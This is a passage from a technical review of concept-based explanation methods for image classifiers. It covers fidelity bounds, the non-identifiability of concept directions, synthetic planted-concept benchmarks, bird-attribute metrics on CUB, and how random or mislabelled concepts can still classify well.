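$$\text{completeness error} \le \text{fidelity error} \le L \times \text{reconstruction error}.$$

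The first inequality holds because decoding the scores and then applying the second stage is one function of the scores, and the best such function does at least as well. The second inequality assumes that the second stage is Lipschitz with constant $L$, so moving the activation by some distance moves the output by at most $L$ times that distance. For a single logit at the last layer, $L$ is the length of the class's weight vector. When clustering replaces the toy activation $(3, 2)$ with $(3, 0)$, the reconstruction error is 2 and $L$ is $\sqrt{5}$, so the zebra logit can be off by at most 4.47, and its actual error is 2.

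A similar result holds for the contributions of single concepts. If the decoder and the second stage are both linear, apart from constants, the contributions add up to the rebuilt logit, so their sum differs from the classifier's logit by exactly the fidelity error. If either is nonlinear, the sum has an extra error, which the theorem bounds using a term that measures how sharply the function curves. These results cover the removal, insertion and gradient contributions from the first section, but not Sobol indices.

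Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, using five kinds of encoder and decoder and 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound just before the final layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. Most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that hardly affect the logits. They also trained new functions to predict the logits from the concept scores, but these reduced the error by at most about 9%, so they recovered little of what the concept scores had lost.

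With a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the contributions was roughly 250 to 700 times the actual error, so it has little practical use there. The guarantees also hold only for the images used to measure the errors.

### Exact logits from the wrong concepts

If the reconstruction is exact, the other errors are zero by the theorem, whichever directions the method found. The first section gave a pair of toy directions that leave no remainder but mix stripes with body shape. Rotating both axes gives another pair, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, each of length 1. The first direction might be interpreted as "striped animal" and the second as "more stripes than body".

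| Quantity | Stripes, body shape | Rotated directions |
|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 3, 2 | 3.54, 0.71 |
| Importances for "zebra" | 2, 1 | 2.12, 0.71 |
| Contributions to "zebra" | 6, 2 | 7.5, 0.5 |
| Importances for "horse" | 0, 2 | 1.41, −1.41 |
| Contributions to "horse" | 0, 4 | 5, −1 |
| Rebuilt logits | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |

The logits match for every possible photograph, because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. SURF's errors are both zero, fidelity is perfect under the ICE measure, and both versions of completeness equal 1. But the explanations differ. Stripes contribute nothing to "horse" with the original directions, while "striped animal" contributes 5 points with the rotated ones. Measures that compare only outputs can't be used to choose between them. In a real network, any set of concepts has infinitely many such alternatives that span the same space.

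Choosing between them takes extra assumptions. Non-negative factorisation rules out $(1, -1)$ because of its negative entry, but it allows the mixed pair from the first section. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a method is certain to recover the factors that produced the images, apart from their order and scale. The paper assumes that the number of factors is known and that each corresponds to a direction in activation space. PCA then recovers the factors if they are uncorrelated, have different variances and lie along perpendicular directions. Independent component analysis, which looks for directions whose scores are statistically independent, does not need the directions to be perpendicular, but it does need the factors to be independent and at most one of them to have a Gaussian distribution.

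Suppose the stripes score is 0 or 3 and the body shape score is 0 or 2, independently. Knowing the stripes score then doesn't help predict body shape. With the rotated directions, the first score is 0 only when both factors are 0, so the second score must then be 0 too. Independent component analysis would detect this dependence and reject the rotated pair.

Real concepts are usually correlated, as wing colour and head colour are in birds. Leemann and colleagues also describe a ResNet50 that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lantern pictures have dark backgrounds. An explanation that merged darkness with the lantern's shape would hide this mistake. For correlated factors, they propose methods that rely on each factor changing different pixels, or changing pixels in a way unrelated to the others. They prove that these methods recover the factors behind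 the images if the assumption holds. Even then, the classifier may rely on some mixture of those factors.

Sparse autoencoders rely on sparsity to choose between directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested whether this finds the right ones, using synthetic data with known features. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On real activations, autoencoders with partly random directions or activation patterns scored close to fully trained ones (0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing). The sparse autoencoder's lead in the SURF benchmark is therefore evidence that its concepts preserve the outputs well, but not that they are the features the classifier uses.

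## Do the methods find concepts planted in synthetic images?

Researchers who draw their own images know which concepts the images contain and which ones decide the label. A planted-concept test uses this knowledge in five steps:

1. Generate images from known parts, such as shapes, letters or objects.
2. Label the images by a known rule that uses some parts and ignores the rest.
3. Train a classifier on them.
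4. Run the explanation method on the classifier without giving it the list of parts.
5. Match the concepts it returns to the planted parts and score the matches.

The Color images in the PACE benchmark also had known concepts, but the explanations were not scored against them. Comparing explanations with known concepts can catch mistakes that output measures miss. In the toy example, the rotated directions reproduce every logit but mix stripes with body shape. How reliably the comparison catches such mistakes depends on the matching rule.

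### Shapes and logical rules

Yeh and colleagues tested ConceptSHAP on synthetic images in 2019. Each of 15 shapes appears in an image with probability one half, independently of the others, at a random place and in a random colour. Every image has 15 yes-or-no labels, which depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is "yes" if shape 3 is present, and another is "yes" if exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present.

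Yeh and colleagues match a concept to a shape by comparing the concept's highest score over all patches of an image with a threshold. The match is the share of images in which either the score is above the threshold and the shape is present, or neither is true. The alignment score is the average of the best matches for the five shapes. A useless concept scores about 0.5 because each shape is in half of the images.

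Suppose the toy stripes score is 0 or 3 and the body shape score is 0 or 2, independently and equally often. The original two directions have an alignment of 1. The first rotated direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives these scores:

| Image contains | Score on the mixed direction |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| body shape only | 1.41 |
| stripes only | 2.12 |
| both | 3.54 |

A threshold of 2 detects stripes perfectly, even though the direction mixes concepts. No threshold on either rotated direction detects body shape in more than 75% of images, so the pair's alignment is 0.875. Mixing lowers the score, but a fairly high score doesn't rule it out.

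Yeh and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to pick the most common shape in the ten patches closest to each concept. Each method returned five concepts.

| Method | Alignment | Relevant shapes identified by people, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 0.876 | 3.9 |
| k-means clustering | 0.864 | 3.8 |
| ACE, using patches | 0.741 | 3.0 |

The methods other than ConceptSHAP returned the same shape twice, merged two shapes into one concept or picked irrelevant shapes. For example, one PCA concept had the same two shapes in all ten patches. ConceptSHAP had an advantage in avoiding irrelevant shapes because it trains its concepts to predict the labels, while PCA and k-means only describe the activations.

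### Letters with pixel masks

ConceptSHAP did much worse on the images in *ECLAD* (Posada-Moreno, Surya and Trimpe, 2022). *ECLAD* proposes a method of the same name that stacks the activations of several layers at each pixel and clusters the pixels, so every concept has a location. The paper tests the method on six datasets of letters, each with 200 images per class and masks marking each component's pixels. In the dataset AB, images in one class contain a cork-textured A and images in the other contain a green B. Every image also has a plus sign and a textured background, which are irrelevant to the label.

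The matching rule compares the locations of a component and a concept. It measures the distance from each pixel of the component to the nearest pixel of the concept, then does the same in the other direction. The sum of these distances, averaged over all images, is the distance between the two. Posada-Moreno and colleagues prefer this to measuring overlap because activations can shift off centre inside a network, so a concept may surround a letter without covering it. They assign each concept to its nearest component and call it "aligned" if that component matters for the label and the distance is below a threshold.

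They then compute two scores. Representation correctness is the average distance of the aligned concepts, with a minus sign, so 0 is best. Importance correctness is

$$\text{IC} = \frac{\text{mean importance of aligned concepts} - \text{mean importance of unaligned concepts}}{\text{highest importance of any concept}},$$

using absolute values. If two aligned concepts have importances of 1.0 and 0.6 and two unaligned ones have 0.1 each, the score is $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. Representation correctness ignores omissions. A method that marks the B precisely and has no concept for the A loses nothing.

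On one ResNet-34 trained on AB, ECLAD returned separate concepts for the A, the B and the plus sign, and gave the plus sign low importance. ACE returned concepts for the B and the plus sign but none for the A, and rated some background patches as important. ConceptSHAP returned two concepts for the B and none for the A or the plus sign. Across five architectures and 20 random seeds, ECLAD had the best importance correctness overall. Its representation correctness was similar to ACE's and better than ConceptSHAP's.

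ConceptSHAP's failure here is consistent with its success in 2019, because it searches for concepts that are sufficient to predict the labels. Predicting the labels of Yeh and colleagues' images requires all five shapes, whereas in AB the B is enough, because any image without a B belongs to the other class.

### The rule that the network learned

The network can take the same shortcut. This is a problem for the whole design because an explanation should describe the network, but these tests compare it with the rule that produced the labels. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that their validation assumes the network learned the intended features.

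At least three rules give the right answer for every image in AB. They disagree only on images that the dataset doesn't contain:

| Possible rule | Cork A | Green B | Green A | No letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B" if there is a B shape, otherwise "A" | A | B | A | A |
| "A" if there is an A shape, otherwise "B" | A | B | A | B |
| "B" if a letter is green, otherwise "A" | A | B | B | A |

If the network learned the first rule, a faithful explanation gives the letter A no importance and therefore scores lower on importance correctness. If the network learned the third rule, the right concept is "green", but the masks cannot separate green from the B shape because both occupy the same pixels.

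The CO dataset has a similar difficulty. Its two letters differ only in the stroke that closes the O on the right. A network can distinguish them by that stroke alone, but the mask covers the whole letter, so a concept that marks just the stroke gets a worse distance than one that marks the entire O.

Posada-Moreno and colleagues reduce the risk by balancing irrelevant components between the classes, training each network until it converges, and repeating everything with many architectures and seeds. Balancing is the most effective, since no accurate network can rely on a plus sign that is equally common in both classes. Training to convergence removes rules that make mistakes on the training images, but all three rules in the table make none. Repetition averages out accidents of training, but it doesn't help if green is easier to learn than the shape of a B, because then all the networks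 may learn green.

It is safer to make the concepts independent, so that every combination occurs, as in Yeh and colleagues' images. A network that gets all 15 labels right for every combination of the five shapes must respond to each shape, and it can't rely on colour instead because the colours are random. The network could still recognise a cross by one of its corners, so even perfect accuracy doesn't show exactly what it detects.

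If some concepts have to occur together, researchers can test the trained network on images for which the rules predict different classes. For AB, one green A and one image without a letter would distinguish the three rules. Such images are easy to synthesize, and they let researchers check what the network learned instead of assuming it.

### Two networks for the same images

In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) tested TCAV on their BARS dataset, noisy images of bars that are red or green and, independently, horizontal or vertical. They trained one network to predict orientation and another to predict colour. The orientation network was right on 100% of test images. If it had used colour instead, it would have been right about half the time, so colour should have practically no importance to the orientation network.

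TCAV nevertheless rated colour as significant at two of the network's three layers. The directional derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation, but TCAV uses only their signs.

Schrouff and colleagues therefore combined TCAV with integrated gradients. Their Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) compares an activation $h$ with a baseline activation $h'$, such as that of a black image:

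$$\text{ICS} = \big[(h - h') \cdot v\big] \int_0^1 \nabla g_k\big(h' + t(h - h')\big) \cdot v \, dt.$$

The first factor is the distance travelled along the concept direction $v$, and the integral is the average slope in that direction. For the toy photograph and a baseline of zero, stripes score $3 \times 2 = 6$, while an added colour reading of 3 with a weight of 0.01 would score only 0.03. But the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, which represents no particular concept, scores $3.4 \times 2 = 6.8$. ICS can therefore be used to rule out a concept that hardly affects the logit, but not to show that a direction represents a concept.

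Schrouff and colleagues scored the two methods by taking a concept's importance in the network that depends on it and subtracting its highest importance for any class in the network that doesn't. Both networks receive the same images, so a method can't score well just by detecting what is in them. The ideal difference for TCAV is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. However, TCAV's scores for irrelevant concepts jumped between 0 and 1 when the researchers retrained the CAVs, while ICS's scores for these concepts stayed close to 0.

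The same pattern appeared on BAM, a dataset of 90,000 images with ten kinds of object pasted onto ten kinds of scene, where one network classifies the object and the other the scene. But ICS needs many example images. When Schrouff and colleagues cut the number of examples on BARS from 30 times the length of the activation to a tenth of that length, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%.

### Collages without a label rule

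The "soft identifiability" benchmark in *Archetypal SAE* (2025) has no rule for a network to learn, so there is no need to guess which rule it learned. Fel and colleagues built 12 datasets of 2,000 collages, each collage showing four different objects, such as gems, from a set of 9 to 20. They passed the collages through vision networks trained earlier on other images and looked for concepts in the activations. Each method could return exactly as many concepts as there were kinds of object.

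The matching rule resembles Yeh and colleagues'. For each kind of object $j$, it picks the latent $i$ and the threshold $\lambda$ that best predict whether the object is present:

$$\text{accuracy}_j = \max_{i, \lambda} \Pr\big[(z_i > \lambda) = y_j\big],$$

where $y_j$ is 1 if the object is in the image and 0 otherwise.

Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoder restricts each concept direction to a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Its accuracy was 0.95–0.96 on four networks, compared with 0.80–0.83 for standard sparse autoencoders, 0.83–0.84 for a variant of non-negative factorisation, and 0.76–0.77 for k-means.

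These scores overstate how well the methods detect objects, because most objects are absent from most collages. With four kinds of object per image, a latent that never responds is right 80% of the time if there are 20 kinds in total, and 56% of the time if there are nine. If the 12 datasets cover each number from 9 to 20 once, such a latent averages 0.71. On that assumption, K-means is only slightly better than a latent that never responds, standard autoencoders cover about a third to two-fifths of the distance from 0.71 to a perfect score, and the archetypal version covers more than four-fifths.

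Without a label rule, the benchmark tests only whether a concept is present in the activation and separate from the others. It cannot test a concept's importance, since no classifier has to use the gems to predict a label. The methods also receive the correct number of concepts in advance, which is unknown for photographs.

### Concepts that occur together

Tests are easier to interpret when the concepts are independent, but real concepts often occur together. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *ICON decomposition* that these correlations mislead any method that scores concepts one at a time. If zebras usually stand on savannah grass, the grass can be partly predicted from a classifier's activations even when the classifier uses only stripes. A CAV or linear probe (a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from the activations) then attributes some of the importance of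 stripes to grass.

Their August 2026 method, ICON, scores all the concepts together. It needs a few hundred images with a label for every concept, and it treats the class label as one more concept. It then works in two stages:

1. Partial least squares finds a weighted mix of concepts and a weighted mix of activation entries that vary together as strongly as possible. ICON subtracts this pair from the data and looks for the next one, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
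2. Within each pair, ICON ranks the concepts by their squared weights. The top concept gets credit for all the variance in the activation mix that it can explain, and each later concept gets credit only for what it adds.

The importances and the unexplained share add up to 1 at every layer. A large unexplained share means that the list omits something important or that the network encodes a concept nonlinearly.

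Suppose stripes and grass have a correlation of 0.6 and the activation is a single number that depends only on stripes. When each is scored alone, stripes explain 100% of its variance and grass explains $0.6^2 = 36\%$. ICON ranks stripes first and gives them 100%, which leaves 0% for grass.

ICON's way of dividing credit works less well if the network uses both concepts. Suppose stripes and grass are scaled to the same variance, and the activation is stripes plus 0.9 times grass. ICON assigns 82% to stripes and 18% to grass, although their weights are nearly equal. Swapping the weights swaps the percentages. Rane and colleagues say that no method can divide shared variance uniquely, and that they chose this convention to reduce false alarms. It is better suited to finding the main shortcut than to comparing two similar ones.

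ICON was tested on ToyBrains, a generator of small images with shapes whose position, colour and intensity follow a known causal graph. Only 15 of the graph's 100 concepts influence the image, and another 60 merely correlate with one of those 15.

The important difference from the earlier tests is where the right answers come from. Rane and colleagues define the true importance of a concept $z$ as the share of a layer's variance that comes from setting $z$ to its different values:

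$$\text{true importance}(z) = \frac{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid \text{do}(z)]\big)}{\text{Var}(h)}.$$

They compute this from each trained network's activations, so it doesn't matter whether the network learned the intended rule. A test based on the labelling rule would have been invalid, because their 90 networks were right only about 76% of the time.

The error below is the share of importance a method assigns to the wrong concepts. The seven competitors include linear probes, two kinds of CAV and four standard regression measures.

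| Layer | ICON | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Second-last hidden layer | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At the logit, the best method was partial $R^2$, which measures how much explained variance drops when one concept is removed from a regression on all of them. At the hidden layers, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the importance that linear probes gave to irrelevant concepts by 8 to 12, compared with at most 1.2 for ICON.

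ICON has a built-in advantage because it measures importance as a share of variance, which is also how the correct answers are defined. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of probes and CAVs partly reflect a different scale. The increase in error with correlation is better evidence against probes, since it compares each method with itself. Even ICON misplaces about a fifth of the importance at the last hidden layer.

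### From shapes to photographs

Synthetic images are easier for these methods than photographs in almost every respect. They have few, distinct parts, and the researcher often knows how many concepts to ask for. A method that fails on synthetic images is therefore unlikely to do well on photographs, but success is much weaker evidence of how it will do on them.

The most direct evidence on photographs comes from planting a concept in them. Rane and colleagues added the outline of a microscope lens to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, and trained a separate network on each version. To confirm that the networks had learned the shortcut, they compared each network's accuracy on test images with and without the lens. The difference grew from 0.2 percentage points for the network trained with the lens on 10% of melanoma images to 7.0 for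 the one trained with it on 90%. The lens's share of ICON's total importance at the logits, across all the listed concepts and classes, rose from about 0% to 43%.

The same experiments included a test for false alarms. The network trained on images without the lens should not rely on it, even if the lens appears mostly on melanomas in the images used for the explanation. ICON gave the lens an importance of less than 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe gave it up to 12% as the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose. Results were similar for a timestamp that appeared in no training image. One version of TCAV gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the images used. The test assumes that an unfamiliar mark has no effect on a network, which seems likely but isn't certain. Comparing the logits for a photograph with and without the mark would show whether this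 is true.

For real images with no planted concepts, Rane and colleagues relied on follow-up experiments. In a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, ICON identified sex as the main shortcut. After retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This supports ICON's result, but researchers can run such a check only after they suspect a specific concept.

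Fel and colleagues tried another substitute for planted concepts in networks trained on ImageNet. They treated each class's weight vector as a "true" direction and measured how closely the nearest concept's direction matched it. With 32,000 concepts on a ResNet50, the average match was 0.31 for a standard sparse autoencoder and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal version, which lets directions differ slightly from the averages of real activations. However, a method could score perfectly by returning the classes themselves as concepts, like the perfect explanation in the SURF sanity check.

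The results are hard to judge when the right answer isn't known. For the class "basketball", Schrouff and colleagues found that ICS ranked the ball first, ahead of the hoop, the floor and the jerseys, whereas ACE had ranked the jerseys ahead of the ball. The two studies used different networks, so both rankings may be right. Posada-Moreno and colleagues ran ECLAD on a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. They matched ECLAD's top concepts by eye to small bulges in the blood vessels and to fatty deposits, both of which doctors look for. No concept matched large haemorrhages, which doctors also look for. They concluded that the network ignores some of the signs doctors use, but it is also possible that ECLAD missed a concept the network uses.

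## Do named concepts mean what their labels say?

A post-hoc concept bottleneck model can classify well even when its concepts have the wrong names, so checking the names requires images annotated with the concepts. The CUB dataset of bird photographs has such annotations, both for attributes such as "white throat" and for the positions of body parts.

### Three metrics on bird photographs

In *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025) rebuilt the post-hoc concept bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues on the CUB dataset. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CUB's 200 bird species and found a concept activation vector for each of 112 attributes, using 100 photographs with the attribute and 100 without it. A linear classifier trained on the concept scores correctly identified 59.1% of the test birds, compared with 75.4% for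 the original network.

Their metric for global importance compares two lists for each concept $j$: the classifier's weights for the 200 species, $\omega_j$, and the annotators' record of which species have the attribute, $t_j$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists,

$$\text{global importance}_j = \frac{\omega_j \cdot t_j}{\lVert \omega_j \rVert \, \lVert t_j \rVert},$$

which runs from $-1$ to 1. "Solid tail pattern" reached 0.64, but many concepts were near zero or negative, and "black eye" scored $-0.63$.

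The black-eye score is less alarming than it looks. Suppose the toy weights for stripes are 2 for "zebra" and 0 for "horse", and the annotators' values are 1 and 0, giving a similarity of 1. Subtracting 2 from both weights lowers both logits by the same amount, so no prediction changes, but the similarity drops to 0. Black eyes are common among birds, so the annotators' values hardly vary between species, and the score mostly reflects whether the weights are positive or negative on average. When Aysel and colleagues used average concept scores instead of weights, the black-eye score rose to 0.82. Subtracting the mean from each list before comparing them would remove this problem.

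The existence metric works on single photographs. It ranks the concepts by contribution (score times weight) and reports the share of the top $l$ that the annotators marked as present:

$$\text{existence}_l = \frac{\text{number of the top } l \text{ concepts present in the image}}{l}.$$

For a photograph of an American redstart, the top five concepts were "white throat", "white back", "plain head", "black throat" and "mainly white". Only "plain head" and "black throat" were right, so the score is 0.4.

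| Photographs and ranking | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified, by contribution | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| All, by contribution | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| All, by concept score alone | 84.3% | 80.1% | 77.2% |
| All, by weight alone | 39.2% | 37.9% | 37.1% |

Even when the model got the species right, its most important concept was missing from the bird 45% of the time. Some of these failures may come from the metric. A negative score times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so "white throat" can rank first because the bird does not have one. The explanation would then be correct but badly worded. Ranking by concept score alone avoids this, which might account for part of the jump to 84.3%. But that ranking also favours attributes that most birds have, and a method that always answered "black eye" would score well too.

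The location metric uses a heatmap of how much each position in the image contributes to a concept's score. The network averages its activations over positions, so these contributions add up exactly to the score. Aysel and colleagues matched 89 of the concepts to one of 12 body parts and checked whether the part's centre fell inside the most active region of the heatmap. They tried three region sizes. The last column gives the hit rate for a region of the same size placed at random.

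| Region, as a share of the image | Top concept correctly placed | Random region |
|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 13.3% | 8.3% |
| 1/4 | 33.4% | 25% |
| 1/2 | 59.0% | 50% |

The heatmaps do only slightly better than chance. A fixed patch in the centre of the picture might do as well, since birds tend to be near the middle. The heatmap for "grey leg" on a nuthatch covered the whole body, and one for "blue crown" highlighted an area near the leg.

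All three metrics treat CUB's labels as the truth, but the labels are only approximate. Most bottleneck studies use a version that gives every photograph of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these labels agree with the original per-image ones on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Legs may be hidden, males and females may differ in plumage, and a single crowd worker labelled each photograph. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) includes an example in which the model confidently predicted six blue attributes for a blue bird while attending to its body. All six count as errors because the species is labelled as another colour in CUB. Label errors lower the score even a perfect method could reach, but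 they probably don't explain why about half of the top concepts are missing.

### Why random concepts classify well

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers directly on the per-image attribute labels, and the best one identified 37.5% of the birds. The post-hoc bottleneck reached 59.1% using scores named after the same attributes, so those scores probably contain information about the species that the yes-or-no labels lack. Some of this information may be legitimate detail, such as the exact shade of a wing. Errors in the labels also account for some of the gap.

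A concept score may contain information that has nothing to do with the named concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term "task leakage" for cases where a concept score contains more information about the class than the true concept does. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model's "young" score also encoded the name of a basketball team, which helped the model predict "male".

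In June 2026, Schmalwasser and colleagues went further and replaced the concepts with random directions. The rotated toy directions show why this can work, since they reproduce both logits for every photograph. Calling them "wheel" and "feather" would not affect this, because a new classifier only has to learn the right weights for their scores.

The general construction assumes that the activations, although they have $d$ numbers each, vary along only $m$ independent directions. If the columns of a matrix $U$ hold these directions, each activation is $h = Uz$ for some shorter vector $z$. A matrix $R$ of $K$ random concepts turns it into the scores $s = Rh = RUz$. As long as $K$ is at least $m$, the matrix $RU$ almost certainly loses no information, and the activation can be recovered from the scores:

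$$h = U(RU)^{+}s,$$

where $^{+}$ marks the pseudoinverse, the matrix that undoes $RU$. Multiplying the result by the original class weights gives the original logits. Every step is a multiplication by a fixed matrix, so a single linear classifier can do them all at once.

The number of random concepts therefore has to match $m$, which can be far smaller than $d$. If the activations lie on a curved surface instead of a flat one, a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that enough random scores roughly preserve the distances between activations. The number of scores needed grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with $d$. Undoing the projection may then require a nonlinear classifier.

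These arguments show that a good classifier exists, but they don't guarantee that training will find it. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore trained linear classifiers on random concepts for CUB, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and synthetic images. As they added random concepts, the activations became easier to reconstruct and accuracy approached that of a classifier with no bottleneck. Bottlenecks with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions.

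*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) found that a model built on random concepts could also still classify some images correctly after losing the most important 10% of those concepts. Its accuracy was about 90% on a flower dataset and about 20% on CIFAR-100.

An equal number of random directions is therefore a useful baseline for any bottleneck's accuracy. But beating it wouldn't prove the names are right, because informative directions can still have the wrong names.

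### The correct rule on Elements

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) created a synthetic dataset called Elements to test what CAVs represent. Each image contains simple objects whose shape, colour, texture, size, brightness and position the researcher controls. They used it to show that a CAV trained for one concept can also encode another, or depend on where in the image the concept appears.

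Schmalwasser and colleagues used objects defined by shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network to identify objects in images of several objects, then froze it. The bottleneck had to classify images of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes.

Because the concepts were known, each bottleneck could be tested with two final classifiers. One learned its weights from the concept scores. The other used the correct rule from concepts to classes, in which "red", "striped" and "square" together mean "red striped square". If the scores measure the concepts they are named after, both classifiers should work. In the toy classifier, swapping the names "stripes" and "body shape" would break a fixed rule that infers "zebra" from "stripes", but not a learned classifier, which would swap its weights to match.

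The first four rows below use correct concept labels but different probe images, the labelled images from which the method learns its concepts. The other rows use images from the task but imperfect labels. CLIP and DINOv3 labels come from the similarity between an image and the concept's name. Grounding DINO, a detector that searches an image for whatever a text describes, labels a concept as present if it detects the concept with enough confidence.

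| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on task images | Learned classifier | Correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-distribution images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
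| CLIP labels | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 labels | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Grounding DINO labels | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned classifier is almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy doesn't distinguish good concepts from bad ones. The correct rule separates them clearly, scoring 0.21 with concepts from out-of-distribution images and 0.04 with Grounding DINO's labels. Random guessing would score about 0.03.

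Concept accuracy can make concept scores look better or worse than they are. Each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent and a detector that always answers "absent" is usually right. That probably helps Grounding DINO reach 0.85, since Schmalwasser and colleagues found that it struggled to detect these concepts at all. In the second row, concept accuracy is only 0.70 but the correct rule scores 0.99, possibly because the concept scores were in the right order but the cut-off between "present" and "absent" was in the wrong place.

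The paper also compares each concept's direction with one learned from the task images and their true labels. The cosine similarity was 0.96 for single objects and 0.47 for the out-of-distribution images. It was only 0.02 for the labels with random errors, even though those concepts were 98% accurate. Very different directions can evidently separate the same images, so a low similarity doesn't show that a concept is wrong.

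*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a related test from November, in which a model's predicted concepts were replaced with the correct ones. This should improve the model's predictions, and it did for three kinds of bottleneck model. But it sharply lowered the accuracy of a label-free model, whose concept labels come from CLIP. That model's final classifier had apparently learned to use something in the concept scores other than the named concepts.

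### Probe images that differ from the task

One cause of wrong concepts is a shift between the probe images and the task images. A direction that separates striped patterns from plain ones may do poorly on small striped squares, even though "striped" means the same thing in both. (Changing the probe dataset can also change the explanation, which is a question of stability.)

A theorem from research on domain adaptation limits the damage. Leaving out two terms that Schmalwasser and colleagues treat as constant or negligible, it says

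$$\text{error on task images} \le \text{error on probe images} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{divergence}.$$

To estimate the divergence, they train a discriminator, a simple classifier that predicts from an activation whether the image came from the probe set or the task. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, the divergence is about $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$. A discriminator that performs at chance has an error rate of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0. An error rate of 0.1 gives 1.6, and a perfect discriminator gives 2.

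On Elements, the estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the accuracy that concepts lost when moved from one kind of image to another. The correlation was above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with Broden, an image collection that post-hoc bottlenecks often use, with labels for objects, parts and textures. The method needs no concept labels for the task images, so researchers can use it whenever they borrow concepts from another dataset.

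The estimate has two weaknesses. First, a discriminator can use any difference between the datasets, including ones that don't affect the concept, so a large divergence suggests a problem but doesn't prove one. Second, one of the omitted terms is negligible only if a single direction can identify the concept in both datasets. The CUB comparison makes this assumption less plausible because it matches "upperparts" in CUB to "body" in Broden, which is a different concept.

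### Random and systematic label errors

Using task images with labels from a vision-language model avoids that shift, but the labels may be wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues asked when such errors matter. Let $\tilde{c}(x)$ be the machine's label for a concept in image $x$, $c(x)$ the true label and $h(x)$ the activation. Training on the machine's labels also gives the best direction for the true labels if

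$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c(x))\, h(x)\big] = 0.$$

The average is zero if the labels are correct. It can also be zero if they are often wrong, as long as the errors aren't systematically related to the activations. A labeller that outputs "boat" whenever it detects water breaks this condition, because the network's activations also respond to water.

Suppose half of the toy photographs have stripes, and someone flips a random quarter of the labels. Now 75% of the striped photographs are still labelled "stripes", and so are 25% of the others. A classifier that learns these frequencies and uses a cut-off of 50% correctly identifies whether each photograph has stripes, even though it agrees with only 75% of the noisy labels. The Elements experiment gave nearly the same figures, 0.75 on the noisy labels and 0.98 on the true ones.

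Now suppose the labeller is wrong just as often, but because it labels every photograph with grass "stripes". If half of the unstriped photographs have grass, a quarter of all labels are wrong. A classifier that fits these labels learns "stripes or grass", and more data won't correct this.

Random flips don't strictly meet the condition either. A flip can only turn "present" into "absent" or the reverse, so in this example the errors average $-0.25$ for striped photographs and $+0.25$ for the others. The flips are still harmless, because they pull all the scores towards the middle without changing which photographs are above the cut-off.

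To measure how systematic the errors are, Schmalwasser and colleagues correlated the label errors for each concept with each number in the activation, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations. They also reported the average size of the errors, since a concept should go wrong only if its errors are both large and systematic. When labels were flipped at random, the correlations almost disappeared. When labels came from CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO, many correlations were statistically significant, both on Elements and on the first 50 CUB attributes.

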